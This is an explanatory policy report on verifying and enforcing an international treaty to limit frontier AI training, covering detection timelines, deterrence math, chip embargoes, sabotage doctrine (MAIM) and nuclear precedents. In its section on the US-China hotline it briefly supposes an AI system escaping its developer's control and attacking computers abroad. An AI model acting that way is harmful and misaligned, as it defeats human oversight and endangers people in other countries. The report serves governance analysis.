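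For example, suppose a government thinks it has a 70% chance of winning the race. It values winning at 100, losing at 0 and a reliable agreement at 50. If it sees no risk of losing control of AI, racing is worth 70, so it refuses the agreement. If it values a loss of control at 0, the same as losing the race, it refuses until it puts that risk above about 29%. If it values a loss of control at −500, a risk of 4% is enough for it to accept.

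Now suppose that a lead does not last, so the winner gets 60 and the loser 40. Racing is then worth only 54, and the government would accept the agreement at a risk above 7% in the first case and above 1% in the second. A rival with a 30% chance of winning would accept in every case, even with no risk. The country in front is therefore harder to persuade, and whether it accepts depends as much on whether leads last as on how dangerous AI is. Verification also matters, because an agreement that the other side can secretly break is worth less than 50.

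Both beliefs appear in public statements, sometimes in those of the same person. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown on safety grounds but also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", according to The Straits Times. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". An adviser quoted by The Straits Times says China sees this zero-sum attitude as the main problem, but China's five-year plan calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology.

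Domestic politics can also change a state's position. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), as summarised by New Books Network, argues that the uncertainty created by a new leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between rivals. In the United States, some of the pressure for limits now comes from Congress. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI.

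### What governments have agreed

By early December 2026, governments had announced several steps on advanced AI, but none of these four limits training.

| Step | Does it bind? | Does it verify? | Does it punish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | No | No | No |
| US-China understanding on military decisions | No published text | No known method | No known penalty |
| Call by 22 leaders | No | No, but it proposes a body that could | No |
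| White House Accord with six companies | No | Partly, through auditors the companies hire | No |

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements. They are almost identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

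The United States and China were due to hold their next exchange in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to compare ways of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The governments later confirmed the date as 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether the meeting took place.

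A separate article in War on the Rocks (2026) classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to prevent misunderstandings. The channel is modeled on the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 and used during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. It could help if an AI system from the US or China escaped its developer's control and attacked computers in the other country. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Earlier US-China hotlines have a poor record. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

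Measures like the hotline can be slow to lead to inspections. The hotline opened 24 years before the superpowers agreed to station inspectors at each other's missile factories.

The understanding on military decisions dates from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the two had agreed that AI should not start major military operations without human involvement. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA. Xi said the two countries should keep AI under human control, without mentioning military operations, according to the Chinese state news agency's account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). When reporters asked Trump what minimal safeguards would mean, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem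 hovořil*.

This promise would be very hard to verify. An inspector would have to show that a person had really made a decision, probably inside a military command centre, where neither side would admit foreigners.

The call by 22 leaders, launched by Finland and Norway on 21 September, comes closer to a treaty. The leaders ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models pass agreed capability levels. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada and Australia, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France, according to Hindustan Times (2026). The United States and China build the most capable models, so the institution would have little to inspect without them.

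China may be the easier of the two to bring into such a body. Its foreign ministry wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). But this position concerns who should write the rules, and does not commit China to letting inspectors into its data centres.

The White House Accord is an agreement between the US government and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI. Trump called it "morally binding". A former official who negotiated security agreements with companies notes in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that nothing in it legally compels the six companies to do anything. In the text, the companies "believe" that each "should" introduce four layers of controls and audits. An enforceable contract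 would use "will" or "shall" instead.

On 3 December the companies each agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA (2026). The auditors will work for the companies they examine, and the published commitments give foreign governments no access to their findings. The audits could still be useful to a later treaty if they got the companies used to keeping records that an outsider can check.

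## Penalties, deterrence and the time left to act

If monitors discover a forbidden training run after it has ended, the state may already have copied the weights to places where nobody will find them. Other governments can still punish the state, but they cannot take the model away. To prevent a breach, they have to stop the run while the chips are still working. The time they have for this is

time left = length of the run − (time to detect it + time to confirm it + time to decide what to do)

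In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues set deadlines for some of these steps. When one party complains about another, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council then calls for an inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours. If the Council takes two days to call the inspection, the inspectors work for two days, and the parties need another two to choose a response, the procedure takes 12 days from the first suspicion.

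Monitors would therefore have to detect the 35-day example run within its first 23 days. The table shows how often they would succeed if runs began at random times and monitors always detected a run that was in progress when they visited.

| Monitoring | Longest wait before detection | 35-day runs stopped in time |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous sensors | 1 day | All |
| Monthly visits | 30 days | 77% |
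| Quarterly visits | 90 days | 26% |
| Yearly visits | 365 days | 6% |

Only continuous monitoring leaves a comfortable margin, about 22 days. Occasional visits can still turn up evidence for a later penalty.

Even continuous monitoring is too slow to stop a short training run. In the 13 days needed to detect the run and complete the procedure, 100,000 H100s could perform 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the two strictest limits proposed for a treaty. A cluster could have at most about 22,000 H100s to stay below 10^25 FLOP in that time, or about 2,200 to stay below 10^24.

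The parties could also shut down the chips before resolving a dispute. The MIRI draft requires owners to switch off any chips whose work inspectors cannot check well enough. A false alarm that kept 100,000 H100s idle for 12 days would cost about $79 million in rent, which the parties could agree to refund.

Stopping a training run late may achieve little. By day 30 of the example run, six-sevenths of the training is done. If the developer has copied the weights, a hidden site with 10,000 chips could complete it in 50 days.

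### When cheating does not pay

A state may decide not to cheat if it expects to fail or to suffer for it. Suppose it gains G from a forbidden run that nobody detects, and loses L if the other parties catch it in time. If they catch it with probability p, cheating does not pay when

p × L > (1 − p) × G, which means p > G / (G + L)

If the penalty is four times the gain, a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter a state from cheating. Monitors might achieve that even against careful states, since the three methods in the earlier example together found 27% of such states' hidden sites. However, a penalty deters a state less if it doubts that others will impose it. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that they will do nothing, the expected penalty once it is caught falls to twice the gain, and the required chance of detection rises to 33%.

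The formula assumes that a state caught cheating gets no benefit from the run. If other states find out only after the cheater has copied the weights, it loses L but keeps G. Deterrence then requires p > G / L.

| Penalty | Chance of detection needed if the run is stopped | Chance needed if the state keeps the model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × gain | 20% | 25% |
| 2 × gain | 33% | 50% |
| Half the gain | 67% | No chance is high enough |
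| One-tenth of the gain | 91% | No chance is high enough |

The last row may describe a government that expects the model to bring lasting dominance, so any realistic penalty looks small by comparison. A government that believes its rival is about to win may also see cheating as self-defence, which makes the gain look even larger.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes an attempt likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes the consequences outweigh the gains even if the attempt succeeds. Strategists often consider denial more stable, but failure has to be nearly certain to deter an attempt when the potential gain is this large. Leaders' dislike of risk may help, since a high chance of losing a huge investment can deter them even when the expected return is good.

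### Inspection and access to chips

The mildest response to a suspicion is to inspect the site. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council has to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. Both the requesting party and the host must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year. If all 23 suspicious buildings from the earlier screening example were in one country, inspectors would need more than a year to visit them.

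While the host prepares to open the site, foreign officials may watch it and search the people and vehicles that leave. They might catch someone with a box of chips, but they would not catch someone sending the model's weights out through a cable, which could take 13 minutes.

If the host refuses entry, the parties need not prove what is inside. Baker and colleagues note that the parties could presume a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or treat the refusal itself as a breach. They should be careful about presuming a violation, because Iraq also kept inspectors out for reasons unrelated to banned weapons.

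Once the Council finds a breach, it can order closer monitoring or require the state to surrender AI hardware. Members could also stop renting chips to the violator. This is the fastest penalty, because a cloud provider can end a customer's access in minutes, but it stops a forbidden run only if the run uses rented chips.

Refusing to sell new chips is slower but affects nearly every country. Belfield (2024) proposes a regime based on this penalty in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An international agency would certify each state's regulation of frontier AI, and only certified states could import advanced chips. Governments would likewise let companies assemble large clusters only if they accepted oversight.

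Access to chips would thus be the reward for joining, and losing it would be the penalty for cheating. Belfield compares the chip supply chain with the nuclear one. Each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Belfield acknowledges that the proposal would be much weaker if better algorithms or distributed training reduced the need for large clusters.

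An embargo also works poorly against a state that already has the chips it needs. A violator with 100,000 H100s can finish a 35-day training run long before it needs another delivery, and China could soften an embargo by making more of its own chips. The United States depends on factories in Taiwan and South Korea and on Dutch machines, so in principle an embargo could hurt it badly. But all three suppliers rely on American military protection, so they would be unlikely to impose one.

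### Sanctions, sabotage and strikes

The next steps in the MIRI draft are trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. These make cheating less attractive, but they usually take months or years to hurt, so they don't stop a training run already in progress.

If these fail, or if there is no time for them, the draft authorises what it calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. A state may act only if it has credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence, and its action must be necessary and proportionate. The state must publicly name its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews each action, but the state does not have to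 wait for its permission.

Scher and colleagues say they spell this out because a clear threat deters better than a vague one. The promise not to retaliate is the least believable part of the draft, since a government may well decide that an attack on its data centre was disproportionate.

Cyber sabotage is less likely to start a war, but it may only delay a training run. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software that the United States and Israel reportedly used to wreck Iranian centrifuges in 2010. MIRI estimates that Stuxnet affected only about 11% of the centrifuges within its reach. A developer can restart a corrupted run from an earlier checkpoint and cut the power to machines under attack before the damage spreads.

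A strike on a large known site would certainly end the run there. It would not destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could restrain governments even without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google.

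"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to disarm all the others. Its rivals would therefore sabotage its AI project before it succeeded, at first in secret, then with open cyberattacks and finally with strikes on data centres. A government that expected this would have little reason to race. The paper calls this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of destroying the project before it succeeds.

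Critics object that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney observe in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI advances in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks has proposed a red line at "intelligence recursion", when many AI systems do AI research without human involvement. MIRI considers this far too late, because the final steps might happen too quickly for anyone to respond.

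Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that deterrence can work without exact limits. American generals have never said precisely which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. This answers the demand for precision better than it answers the problem that automation advances in small steps. AI companies already report that their models speed up research, and a rival watching from outside could hardly tell when that research stopped needing people.

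The next objection is that states may hide their projects or spread them over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, and that protecting a project takes time and money away from research. That is true of the largest sites, but a government that feared sabotage would have a strong reason to pay for protection. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattack, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and be dangerously unstable.

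Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project others destroy, so it might as well try. This is probably the most serious difficulty with deterrence. In the terms used above, L is close to zero, so sabotage would have to succeed almost every time to deter such a state. MIRI reports that sabotage slowed both sides' projects but never halted them in the few tabletop exercises its author had seen.

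Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is useful even if it does not stop a determined state. It makes racing harder and can discourage developers from using the riskiest methods. A state that ignores every warning also reveals its intentions, which would help others justify stronger measures.

Those stronger measures might start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja think the danger comes from the race itself, and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce it. States might indeed attack each other's projects without a written doctrine, but a doctrine that makes such attacks seem normal could make them more likely.

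The two camps partly agree. MIRI wants red lines at an earlier and more visible stage, such as chip production or the building of large clusters, and a treaty could define them. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification. In both cases, inspectors would check what states are doing, and the threat of sabotage would back up the inspections. A state would still have to let the first inspectors in, and MIRI points out that threats cannot easily force it to do so if nobody can see which projects to threaten.

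Other researchers want to rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience as an alternative to preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient without slowing American progress. This strategy might calm a government afraid of falling behind, but it would not stop anyone from training a model that its developers could not control.

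### What happened after nuclear breaches

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors oversaw the destruction of Iraq's banned weapons. Iraq obstructed their work, which eventually led the United States and Britain to bomb the country for four days in December 1998. The inspectors left just before the attack and did not return for almost four years. During that time, foreign governments knew much less about Iraq's weapons, and in 2003 the United States and Britain went to war over stocks that did not exist.

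North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. The IAEA later demanded a special inspection because intelligence pointed to undeclared plutonium. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept building weapons. The treaty may have helped delay the test, which came 21 years after North Korea joined, though a poor country would have needed many years in any case.

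Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then went far beyond the limits. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined nine days later. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants then in operation, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Since then Iran has kept inspectors out of every bombed site and out of another enrichment plant it declared at Isfahan.

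Iran's enriched uranium is now harder to account for than its nuclear plants. Before the strikes, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had located 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. They no longer know what has become of it, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the agency's director, said in October 2026 that it had seen no attempt to repair the damaged plants.

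A new war began in February 2026. In June the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending it, and Grossi expected inspections to resume, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). By mid-November, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant. On 15 November an Iranian deputy foreign minister ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war was definitively over. He suspected the agency wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked.

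Reports differ on whether Iran's nuclear sites have been attacked again. La Nouvelle Tribune says bombs hit Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan during the new war, while The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* says there have been no major strikes on them since June 2025.

In both Iraq and Iran, bombing led to inspectors losing access. In Iran it also did more damage to the factories than to the enriched uranium they had produced. An attack on a data centre could likewise do more damage to the computers than to the model weights, which are far easier to hide than 440 kilograms of uranium. The attacked state would also have good reason to expel inspectors from its other data centres, if only because their reports might help the attacker choose its next target.

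### When a great power cheats

The IAEA's board reported Iran's non-compliance to the Security Council in September 2026, but Russia and China can veto any action there. In November they joined Iran in saying that inspections could fully resume only after attacks and threats ended, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. A violator with its own veto would be even better protected than one that relies on an ally's.

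The MIRI draft has the same weakness. The United States and China would both sit on the Executive Council, so either could block a challenge inspection on its own territory. The draft partly compensates by giving both countries all the technical body's information and letting each run its own verification. Each could then judge for itself whether the other was complying, but could not make the other accept its conclusion.

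A state can punish a violation without a vote by leaving the agreement and resuming training. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations. The threat of withdrawal can strongly deter a state that highly values the other side's restraint. But withdrawing also harms the state that does it, particularly if it signed because it feared what both sides might build. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and racing.

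Technology could instead make the penalty automatic. Scher and colleagues suggest chips that stop working unless several parties keep renewing their licences, or switches with which the United States and China could permanently disable each other's clusters. Key data centres could also be located in third countries, which could confiscate them. Both governments would have to accept that a rival could shut down much of their economy in a crisis. Baker and colleagues recommend guarding against such abuse by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. However, if the accused is one of those parties, it could again veto action against itself.

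Sceptics conclude that no treaty can bind a nuclear power. They point out that after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, other governments imposed sanctions and sent weapons but did not fight Russia directly. The Soviet Union also ran its secret biological weapons programme for years without penalty under the treaty that banned it.

Supporters reply that sanctions and military aid on that scale are substantial, and that no government has yet regarded a treaty breach as a threat to everyone's survival. Nuclear powers have also kept demanding promises, such as destroying almost 2,700 missiles. In 1989 the Soviet Union admitted that a radar near Krasnoyarsk broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and agreed to dismantle it. The United States had refused to conclude a new agreement on long-range missiles until it did so.

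The record suggests that nuclear powers comply when they want the other side to keep its promises too, and that pressure can sometimes correct a breach. Outsiders have much less power to force them to comply. The radar case took years to resolve, and the radar never came into operation during that time, whereas a forbidden training run could finish before the first diplomatic meeting.

### States that stay out or leave

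A treaty cannot bind a state that has not signed it, but members could penalize that state by cutting off its access to AI chips and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues would at first still let non-members rent monitored chips in member countries, but members could end this too. Most countries make no advanced chips, so losing both the supply and the rentals would probably prevent them from carrying out a large training run, provided that smuggling stayed small.

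The draft also allows Protective Actions against non-members as self-defence. The legal case is doubtful, because Article 51 of the UN Charter concerns self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Members can promise not to punish one another for such a strike, but that promise does not bind the state they hit.

A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and it can still face Protective Actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues found no clear precedent for such demands, and many governments might refuse to sign a treaty that they could leave only by giving up an industry.

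A state that leaves openly could also ignore the notice period, expel the inspectors and start training at once. The time the other parties then have to act depends on the hardware it keeps. The draft lets the Executive Council limit yearly chip production so that no member can build up a large reserve. If the parties instead destroyed existing chips and dismantled the supply chain, a state might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's models, even though this gives much less warning.
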